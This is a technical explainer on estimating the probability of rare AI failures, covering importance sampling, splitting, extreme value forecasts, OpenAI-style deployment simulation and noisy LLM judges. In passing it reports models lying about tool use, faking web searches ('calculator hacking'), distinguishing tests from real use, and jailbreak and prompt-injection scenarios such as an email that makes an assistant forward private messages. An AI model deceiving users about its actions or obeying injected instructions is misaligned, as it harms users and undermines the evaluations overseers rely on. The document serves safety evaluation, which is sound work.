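Uesato and colleagues also tried a less dependable method, which was to replay every starting condition that had caused a failure during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but for one humanoid agent it found none, although the agent still failed from other starting conditions. The agent had apparently learned to handle the replayed ones.

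*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a surrogate to search for failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the overall failure probability. A surrogate is a statistical model that is fitted to the results of the runs so far and takes little compute to run. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome of a case nobody has run and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. A tester can then run the system on cases where the surrogate predicts failure or where its prediction is still uncertain. The paper's stated goals include finding all the failure regions and covering the whole space of possible cases with as few runs as possible.

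### A confident estimate that misses most failures

Coverage matters because the usual error calculation can't reveal a missing region. In the assistant example, the red team found 500 failures, all on odd inputs that make up one request in a billion, but failures on ordinary-looking requests bring the true failure probability to about one in 100,000. Suppose a tester builds a proposal from the 500 failures, and half of its draws are odd inputs that fail, each with a weight of two in a billion.

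With 1,000 draws, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.000000002, or one in a billion. This is 10,000 times too low, even though the apparent relative error is only about 3 percent. More draws from the same proposal would shrink the apparent error without correcting the estimate.

A common precaution is to mix some ordinary cases into the proposal. If one draw in ten comes from the deployment distribution, the proposal covers every failure and the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests is correct. But only one draw in a million hits one of the missing failures, so about 999 out of 1,000 tests of this size still miss them and give an estimate of roughly one in a billion, which is far too low. In the remaining test, a single failure with a weight of 10 pushes the estimate to about one in 100, which is 1,000 times too high.

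Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator has the same weakness. If the predictor scores some dangerous conditions too low, a limited sample will often underestimate the risk. Training the predictor on weaker agents helps because it tends to make the predicted probabilities too high. They also suggest running direct sampling alongside the estimator and using the direct result if it contains at least several failures. For the assistant above, a million direct trials would produce enough failures to reveal the error.

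Liu and colleagues measured what happens when a proposal covers only part of the failure event. They set up each method for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples. The table gives the estimates per 100,000 stories. Twisted SMC is another method that learns to steer the model towards the rare event.

| Method | Score of at least 5 | Score of at least 3 |
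|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (reference) | 4.4 | 28.9 |
| Importance sampling with an altered model | 4.5 | 12.1 |
| Twisted SMC | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations and then score | 4.2 | 28.5 |

All the methods did well on the event they were set up for. On the wider event, the two methods with specialised proposals missed about 60 percent of the failure probability, because they rarely produced the milder toxic stories. Weighted ensemble kept drawing from the original model, and its estimate stayed close to the reference. A tester who knows the definition has changed can build a new proposal. The danger is greater when a proposal misses part of the original event, because nothing prompts the tester to replace it.

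### Estimates of zero and estimates that are too high

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on small language models with one, two and four layers, using eight types of random input and 256 target tokens for each combination of model and input type. They compared the estimates with reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion direct samples. Each method had a budget equivalent to 65,536 runs of the model. With that budget, direct sampling would almost never produce one of the target tokens.

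Two of their methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that produce the target token. The first treats each position in the input separately and raises the probability of tokens that help produce the target. The second, the adaptation of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, can also find combinations of tokens that work together. The first method did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger models, where interactions between tokens matter more.

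Their main alternative works without finding any such input. For n random inputs, it records the model's internal activations just before the model chooses a token, then splits each set of activations into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial examples. With 65,536 inputs, that is about 4.3 billion, enough for a few to produce even a very rare token. But the calculation assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

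Wu and Hilton argue that such a method could work where searching would almost certainly fail. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled number computed from that input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. In their experiments, however, both search methods did better than the activation method.

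That ranking came after an adjustment that no tester could make in practice. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate P̂ of a true probability P with the loss

$$\frac{P}{\hat{P}} - \ln\frac{P}{\hat{P}} - 1$$

This error measure is zero for a perfect estimate and infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often returned. The researchers therefore fitted a correction to each method's outputs, using the true probabilities of other target tokens. Someone testing a new model for a rare failure doesn't have the true probabilities needed to fit such a correction.

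Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the correction. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produced them. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most strongly for the rarest tokens. A developer who took the search methods' results at face value would conclude that many rare failures never happen.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a splitting method that works on internal activations. It scores each activation by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest competitor. At each level, it keeps the highest-scoring activations, copies them and moves the copies at random. The method needs a statistical model of which activations normally occur, so the estimate is only as good as that model. It may also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

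To compare the methods fairly, they used a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero:

$$\int_P^{\hat{P}} \frac{t - P}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

Here ε is a tiny positive number, and α controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too low gives about the same loss as one that is ten times too high. At α = 2, the loss penalizes underestimates more, and without ε it is equivalent to Wu and Hilton's loss. The table gives approximate losses with ε ignored, scaled so that they don't depend on P.

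| Error in the estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times too high | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 10 times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |

The choice of α can determine which of two estimators is better. If one is always ten times too high, and the other is three times too high half the time and ten times too low the other half, the second has the lower average loss at α = 1.5 (1.79 against 2.96). At α = 2, the first does (1.40 against 3.56), because the higher α penalizes underestimates more heavily relative to overestimates.

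Parulekar and Liu found this reversal with the real methods. At α = 1.5, their splitting method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the activation method had lower loss than splitting because its estimates were usually too high, so they did not incur the heavy penalty for underestimates. Its errors also varied less from token to token.

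A developer deciding whether to release a system may reasonably prefer an estimator that tends to exaggerate a catastrophic risk. But this tendency was observed on small models, and the same method could underestimate the risk on a different model. The reference values are also least precise where the methods differ most. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences, which gives a relative error of about 48 percent.

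### Small models, fixed prompts and access to the model

The lowest probabilities that researchers have checked against direct sampling come from the simplest systems. Wu and Hilton, working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested models with at most four layers on random inputs and single output tokens, as did Parulekar and Liu. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that a developer could simply filter out a dangerous single token. The failures developers worry about usually involve long texts or a series of actions.

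Angell et al. and Liu et al. study whole responses from larger models, but each estimate applies to one fixed prompt, and neither tested agents that act over many steps. Angell et al. explain how their method could extend to longer conversations. The weight would be the product of the weights for each of the model's turns, and a tester would need a simulated user to write the replies. Estimating the probability of failure across everyone who uses a system would also require knowing how often each prompt occurs.

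The methods also differ in what the developer must provide. Importance sampling requires the probability of each sampled response under both the original model and the proposal. Angell and colleagues also need the model's parameters to make the altered copy, and they leave a version that works without the parameters to future work. Yang and colleagues need the parameters too, because they change them directly to build their proposal.

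Weighted ensemble doesn't need access to the model's internals if the tester can pause a response, score the unfinished text and have the model continue from several copies of it. Liu and colleagues found that this version was competitive with the importance samplers on Llama-3.1-8B, but less than half as efficient as direct sampling in the story about the cabinet. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read finished responses can't use any of these methods to estimate a per-query probability, and must use direct sampling.

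## The deployment distribution: where the probabilities come from

A tester who samples directly has to draw cases as they occur in real use, and one who weights samples has to know how probable each case is. Both need a deployment distribution. A failure rate depends on the system, the distribution and the detector, and can change when any of them does.

Take the assistant that gives dangerous advice about paracetamol in 105 of its billion requests a day. Plain questions about the dose cause 100 of these failures, and long requests that mix several medicines and units cause five. Suppose a chain of nursing homes starts using the assistant for its medication charts, and the long requests, which fail half the time, rise from one in 100 million to one in 100,000. The failure probability is now

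$$P(E) = 0.001 \times 0.0001 + 0.00001 \times 0.5 = 0.0000051$$

The assistant now gives 5,100 dangerous answers a day instead of 105, although the model has not changed. An estimate that was exactly right for last month's requests would now be too low by a factor of almost 50.

The detector can have a similar effect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applied several definitions of failure to each model's 9,000 responses to the same 90 prompts. The broader definitions also counted gibberish or responses that should have been refusals, and the ratio between the models' failure rates changed with the definition.

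### Replaying past conversations with a new model

A company that runs a chat service has a record of what people send it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a method called deployment simulation, which uses this record to forecast a new model's failure rates. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the new model write the next response. A grader, another language model with written instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, labels the response. The share of responses it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

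This is direct sampling, with the old model's conversations standing in for the new model's:

$$P_{\text{new}}(E) \approx \sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,P_{\text{new}}(E \mid x)$$

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were content or conduct that OpenAI does not allow, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing the results of a tool. (The researchers also searched the replayed responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.)

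The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the results but not entirely pre-release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Replayed conversations also look less like a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from real use or from an evaluation, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 percent. The model may still be able to tell real and replayed conversations apart in a way that its answers don't show.

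### Found failures as predictors of rates

OpenAI already had another test, Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. If such a collection of found failures predicted failure rates, a new model that did better on it should also fail less often in use.

The researchers could compare the two methods in nine categories across three model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2, then to GPT-5.4. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, deployment simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

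A model's failure rate on a collection of challenging prompts can change very differently from its failure rate in real use. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate at which the model complied with requests about violent crime in real use fell from about 25 to 16 per 100,000 responses, but its failure rate on the challenging prompts rose from 2.1 to 2.9 percent. For non-violent crime, the failure rate on the challenging prompts dropped from 7.7 percent to zero, while the rate in real use only fell from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

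The 12-to-7 result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts, where deployment simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts are ties in the extremism category, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test gave no predicted direction. Without those three cases, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10. At the forecast rate for extremism of 1.3 per 100,000, a replay of 200,000 conversations would also contain only two or three examples.

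The researchers also tried to predict failure rates in real use from the failure rates on the challenging prompts. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of both rates for the three earlier models and used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. Deployment simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories. For non-violent crime, the real rate was 11.4 per 100,000, and deployment simulation predicted 12.0 while the fitted line predicted 0.7. The overall difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

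### Where the forecasts failed

Deployment simulation did not beat, overall, the much simpler forecast that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
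|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 21 times too low, while using the old model's rate as the forecast would have been only about three times too low.

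For a forecast p and an observed failure share r, the researchers' score is

$$-\big[r\ln p + (1-r)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

and lower is better. This score gives common failures much more weight. Forecasting half the true rate costs about 100 times as much in a category with 200 failures per 100,000 as in one with two. The large gain on lying about tools and the large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. A good forecast for extremism hardly affects the average, although a developer might care about extremism more than about needless web searches.

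Deployment simulation did better than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer most needs to know about large changes. But nobody knows before the release which categories will change a lot, so the developer can't use the simulation for those and the old rates for the rest.

Errors could arise because people may use a new model differently, or because the simulated environment may differ from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between that result and the rate in actual use must come from the replay environment or from chance. They found that this gap caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was software that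 generated responses differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it.

That is encouraging, because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But the conversations also change over time. For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as changes to the model's standing instructions. The researchers used conversations from a long period, and they conclude that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

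Agents make the environment harder to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. A third model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, at first chose the imitation 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, once the imitator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

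Even a perfect replay would describe only the traffic it replays. The main study used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, OpenAI employees, the coding product Codex, access through other companies' software and every conversation with an attached file. If the nursing homes use a business account or attach photographs of their charts, the sample would include none of their requests. The study also replayed one response at a time, so it didn't capture how a user might react to the new model's answer.

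Replaying conversations also can't reliably measure the probability of rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure with a probability of one in 10 million has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations.

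### Conversations that outsiders can use

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, so the OpenAI researchers repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing.

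Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95 percent of the predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but often too coarse to tell whether a new model is better than the last. The errors were far larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting.

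Outsiders also can't usually read the private reasoning that helps a grader recognise a model's deception. In the original study, withholding this reasoning increased the average error on the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that withholding it most hindered graders in detecting when a model conceals its uncertainty.

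### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Estimating a failure rate by replay requires at least a few failures. Jones and colleagues instead forecast failures from tests in which none may have occurred. They use each query's probability of causing a failure, which can be measured even when it is tiny. If the failure is one exact sentence of harmful instructions, the tester can multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's successive tokens, without the model ever writing it. The tester can then distinguish a query with a one-in-a-million chance of failure from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, although both would almost always look safe in an ordinary test.

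Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000) is roughly the highest failure probability a tester should expect among 1,000 queries, and Q(100,000) is roughly the highest among 100,000. The task is to estimate Q(100,000) from the first 1,000 queries.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that under fairly general conditions the upper ends of very different distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, after converting each per-query probability P into a score ψ = −ln(−ln P). The score rises with P. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the Gumbel shape implies that for high scores

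$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where a is negative. The tester takes the ten highest scores in the test, fits a straight line to find a and b, and extends it. Setting S equal to 1/n and converting the score back into a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}, \qquad k = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad C = e^{b/a}$$

Suppose, for example, that a test of 1,000 queries gives C = 28.4 and k = 0.125. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln Q(n) by 0.75.

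| Number of queries n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million | test |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 | forecast |

None of the 1,000 test queries comes close to failing routinely, but among 100,000 queries the tester should expect one that fails about once in 850 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models, each before and after safety training. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

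Other tests were less accurate. Across all settings, the extreme-value method's forecasts of the highest per-query probability were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method, so it is less likely to give false reassurance. For the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful sentence, the extreme-value method's average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude and the simpler method's was 2.5 when the test had 1,000 queries.

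Defining failure as one exact sentence is narrow, since a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query and looked for a keyword anywhere in each response. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these failures were also much more common.

Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The prediction holds only if the pattern continues. They tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. They also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If the riskiest deployment queries belong to a type that the test barely includes, ten scores from the test can't show how high that type's probabilities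 are. The researchers did not study attackers who change their queries in response to the model.

### A population with a stated share of attackers

If a developer doesn't know how many users are attackers, it can calculate the failure rate for several possible shares. Wang and colleagues do this in *SCARCE* with the adversarial fraction η. They assume that ordinary users contribute almost nothing, which leaves

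$$P(E) \approx \eta\,P_{\text{attack}}$$

In their experiment, one language model attacks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewriting its request for up to 20 turns, and another judges the responses. The attacks succeed in roughly 5 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the turn. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the failure probability is roughly 5 to 25 in 100,000.

*SCARCE* estimates this probability with a form of multilevel splitting. Its score comes from the judge's internal activations, which show how close a response is to known jailbreaks. A high score doesn't always mean a jailbreak, so the method estimates how often the score passes a threshold and then applies a correction:

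$$P(\text{jailbreak}) = P(\text{high score}) \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. If 10 in 100,000 responses score high, 80 percent of those are jailbreaks, and half of all jailbreaks score high, the estimated jailbreak rate is 10 × 0.8/0.5, or 16 in 100,000.

With the best score, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 percent on average, for values of η between 0.001 and 0.1. But the reference values came from a finite sample and were themselves uncertain by about 27.9 percent in either direction. The method therefore agrees with direct counting to within that uncertainty, but its estimates could differ from the true values by more than 2.6 percent on average.

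The correction also depends on the type of attack. When Wang and colleagues switched to attacks that add an optimised string of characters, the old correction gave an error of about 42 percent. After they remeasured precision and recall on the new attacks, the error was 2.93 percent. A developer facing an unfamiliar attack has no labelled examples for this measurement.

The largest uncertainty is in η, the fraction of requests that are attacks, which the method takes as given. If attacks succeed 10 percent of the time and the assistant receives a billion requests a day, an η of one in 10,000 means 10,000 successful attacks a day, and an η of one in 100 means a million. An error of a few percent in the attack's success rate matters little by comparison. Ignoring failures caused by ordinary users is also safe only when η is large enough. If ordinary users cause one failure per 100,000 requests,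 they add about a tenth to the total when η is one in 1,000, but they cause ten times as many failures as attackers do when η is one in 100,000.

### When existence matters and when frequency does

An attacker who adapts has no fixed distribution of inputs. Once an attack works, its author repeats it and others may copy it, so η rises because the system is vulnerable. What the attacker can achieve depends on the best input within reach:

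$$\max_{x \in X_B} P(E \mid x)$$

Here X<sub>B</sub> is the set of inputs that an attacker with budget B can find. The deployment distribution has dropped out of the formula.

Suppose a particular wording in an incoming email can trick an email assistant into forwarding private messages. No ordinary email contains that wording, so a replay of ten million old emails finds no failure. An attacker tests variations on his own account at one cent per attempt, and after 5,000 attempts, or 50 dollars, he has a wording that works 30 percent of the time. If he sends it to 100,000 users before anyone notices, the assistant will forward private messages from about 30,000 of them. For the assistant's developer, a single counterexample from a red team is more informative than the replay.

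For a failure to be exploited, an attacker has to find an input that causes it. If that took 10<sup>15</sup> attempts at a cent each, the search would cost 10 trillion dollars, and the weakness would be harmless until someone discovered a cheaper method. The developer therefore needs to know whether an attacker with a realistic budget can find a failure, and a red team with at least that budget can help determine this.

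When ordinary users cause failures by accident, a known failure may matter less than an undiscovered one. Suppose a developer must choose between two versions of the assistant that gives medical advice. Testers have found one input that makes the first version recommend a dangerous dose, but people send such an input only once in a trillion requests. They have found no failure in the second version, but it fails once in 100,000 requests. At a billion requests a day, the first version gives a dangerous answer about once every three years, while the second gives 10,000 a day. If nobody is trying to cause the failure, the developer should release the first version, even though it is the only one in which testers found a failure.

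A rate that small can also matter because the failure is severe. For example, an agent might give wrong tax advice in one request out of 100,000, at an average cost of 100 dollars to the user. With a billion requests a day, the expected loss is a million dollars a day. The same agent might also disable a payment network once in a trillion requests, causing 10 billion dollars of damage each time. The expected loss is then 10 million dollars a day, ten times as much, even though the chance of at least one such failure within a year is only about 31 percent.

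The developer would need 3 trillion trials without the second failure, or about eight years of requests, to show by direct sampling that it is no more common than one in a trillion. OpenAI therefore recommends conventional targeted tests for rare but severe dangers, and deployment simulation for problems that users are likely to encounter. If a targeted test shows that the agent can disable the payment network, the developer has good reason to fix the problem before anyone knows how often it would happen.

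## Defining the failure and detecting it

Before testing whether an agent can disable a payment network, or how often it would, a developer has to decide what counts as disabling one. The definition might include a ten-minute outage, or only an outage that stops payments for a day. The developer also needs a detector that can apply this definition to every run before starting to search for failures or estimate their probability. The search and the estimate use the detector differently.

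| Method | What the detector supplies | Effect of a false alarm | Effect of a missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The score that guides the next attempt and the verdict that ends the search | The search may stop at a harmless case | The search passes over a real counterexample |
| Direct sampling | The count of failures | The count is one too high | The count is one too low |
| Importance sampling | The verdict on whether a case's weight counts | The estimate includes a harmless case's weight, which may be large | The estimate leaves out a real failure's weight |
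| Splitting | Usually the score that decides which partial runs to copy, and the final verdict | The tester copies runs that only look dangerous | The tester drops runs that were heading for failure |

### How false alarms swamp a rare failure

Suppose a detector recognises 90 percent of real failures and wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. The true failure probability is one in a million, and the tester draws a billion responses by direct sampling.

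| | Responses | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless responses | 999,999,000 | 999,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,899 |

Counting alarms gives a failure rate of about one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times too high. Only one alarm in 1,112 marks a real failure. A model that never failed would also set off about a million alarms, so the tester could hardly tell the two models apart.

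A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 is also optimistic for a language-model judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a test of how well GPT-5.4 could identify similar pairs of comments about scientific papers. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 others, a false-alarm rate of 3.2 percent. Judging harm is a different task, but the same rate would give our tester 32 million false alarms.

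Missed failures distort a rare rate much less than false alarms do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses a language model to measure how often its users see content that breaks the rules. If the model misses 10 percent of violations, the measured rate falls by 10 percent, whether violations are common or rare. False alarms come from harmless content, so they add about the same amount to the measured rate however rare violations are. When one view in 1,000 is a violation, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 nearly doubles the measured rate, even if the model also misses a tenth of the violations. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions to the model mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping the share of missed violations within a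 limit.

### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them. As before, let t be the share of real failures that the detector recognises (its sensitivity) and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. If P is the true failure probability, the share A of responses that set off an alarm is

$$A = tP + f(1-P) = f + (t-f)P$$

Subtracting f and dividing by t − f gives

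$$P = \frac{A-f}{t-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges.

This correction works well when failures are common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a scanner flagged 26.1 percent of skills, which are packages that extend what an AI agent can do, as having security vulnerabilities. In a hand-checked set, it had recognised 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 sound ones. Correcting for these errors gives a rate of 26.5 percent. The two rates are close, despite the scanner's substantial errors, because the vulnerable skills it missed and the sound ones it flagged nearly cancelled out.

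For the failure with a probability of one in a million, the correction also returns exactly the right answer if the tester knows that f is 0.001. The table shows the results if the tester's value for f is slightly wrong.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected failures per million |
|---|---|
| 0.00099 (1 percent too low) | 12.1 |
| 0.000999 (0.1 percent too low) | 2.1 |
| 0.001 (correct) | 1.0 |
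| 0.001001 (0.1 percent too high) | −0.1 |
| 0.00101 (1 percent too high) | −10.1 |

An error of one in a million in f is as large as the failure probability, so it can double the estimate or push it below zero. To measure f with a standard error of one in a million, the tester would need about a billion responses confirmed as harmless without the detector. A tester who could check that many responses would not need the detector, because a billion random responses contain about 1,000 real failures, which the tester could count directly.

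Even if f were known exactly, this test's estimate would be too noisy to use. The number of false alarms in a billion responses has a standard deviation of about 1,000, which is more than the 900 real alarms, so the corrected estimate would have a relative error of about 111 percent.

Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the combined uncertainty. With hats for estimated values, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat A) + \hat P^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat t) + (1-\hat P)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)}{(\hat t-\hat f)^2}$$

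When failures are rare, the formula multiplies the uncertainty about t by almost zero and the uncertainty about f by almost one. Pinterest therefore bases the size of its checks on harmless items. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but it applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or when the model's bias approaches the smallest change Pinterest wants to detect.

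### Error rates from the wrong model

The judge's error rates also have to apply to the system under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when testers avoid collecting new human labels by measuring a judge's errors on one model and using them to correct the results of another.

Suppose model A fails once in 1,000 responses and model B once in 2,000. The judge flags 90 percent of the failures in both, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of A's harmless responses and 2 percent of B's. If researchers use A's error rates to correct the measured failure rates of both models, they get the right rate for A but 1.2 percent for B. B then looks about 12 times as likely to fail as A, though it is half as likely.

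Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, where judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. A perfect judge has a t − f of 1, and a judge that guesses has a t − f of 0. On biology questions, one judge's t − f was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Assuming that the judge's error rates were the same for both models produced a confident estimate of the difference in accuracy with the wrong sign.

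Another method estimates the failure probability from human labels of the model's own responses and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise. Fiedler found that this was the more stable method when the judge was poor. But if the failure probability is one in a million, a person who labels 10,000 responses will almost certainly see no failures, so the judge can do little to improve the estimate.

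Uncertainty about a scorer's error rates can make a comparison inconclusive even when the outcomes are common. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a difference between two test conditions, corrected for the scorer's errors. With uncertainty about those errors included, the interval ran from −15 to +20 percentage points, so it did not show which condition had the higher rate.

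### Checking the alarms by hand

People can estimate the number of failures without knowing f by checking a random sample of the alarms. In the test with a billion responses, a person who reads 10,000 of the 1,000,899 alarms should find about nine real failures. Scaling up to all the alarms gives roughly 900 real failures, with a relative error of about 33 percent, and dividing by t gives a total of about 1,000. Failures are about 900 times as common among the alarms as among all the responses.

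Importance sampling can further reduce the number of flagged cases that a person has to read. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 draws fail, each with a weight of 1/200,000. The other 800 are harmless and have an average weight of about 1.25, so a single false alarm among them raises the estimate from about one in a million to more than one in 1,000. But the detector flags only about 181 cases, so a person can read them all and discard the false alarms.

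Neither kind of check finds the failures that the detector missed. In the billion responses, 100 real failures are among the 999 million that the detector did not flag, or about one in every 10 million. Testers therefore usually have to measure t on failures they already know about, and these may be easier to recognise than the rest.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes how badly this can go. A language-model judge monitored agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation, and it caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. In one set of conversations, the judge reported no failures at all. The paper concludes that without human data, this result puts no upper limit on the true rate. If the tester knows t, the rule of three for n clean trials becomes

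$$\frac{3}{nt}$$

With t = 0.2, 10,000 clean trials give an upper bound of 15 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If t could be zero, there is no bound.

### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

False alarms are much less of a problem for a search, because the tester needs only one real failure and can check each hit. Checking 500 hits at a minute each takes a little over eight hours, while checking the million alarms from the direct sample at the same pace would take almost two years without a break.

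However, a search can have a far higher proportion of false alarms than a random sample, because it favours whatever the judge scores highly. A harmless response that the judge wrongly flags earns the same reward as a dangerous one and may be easier to produce. A search that simply makes many attempts has the same problem. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses, an attacker who tries 10,000 variations of a request should expect ten alarms from a model that never fails.

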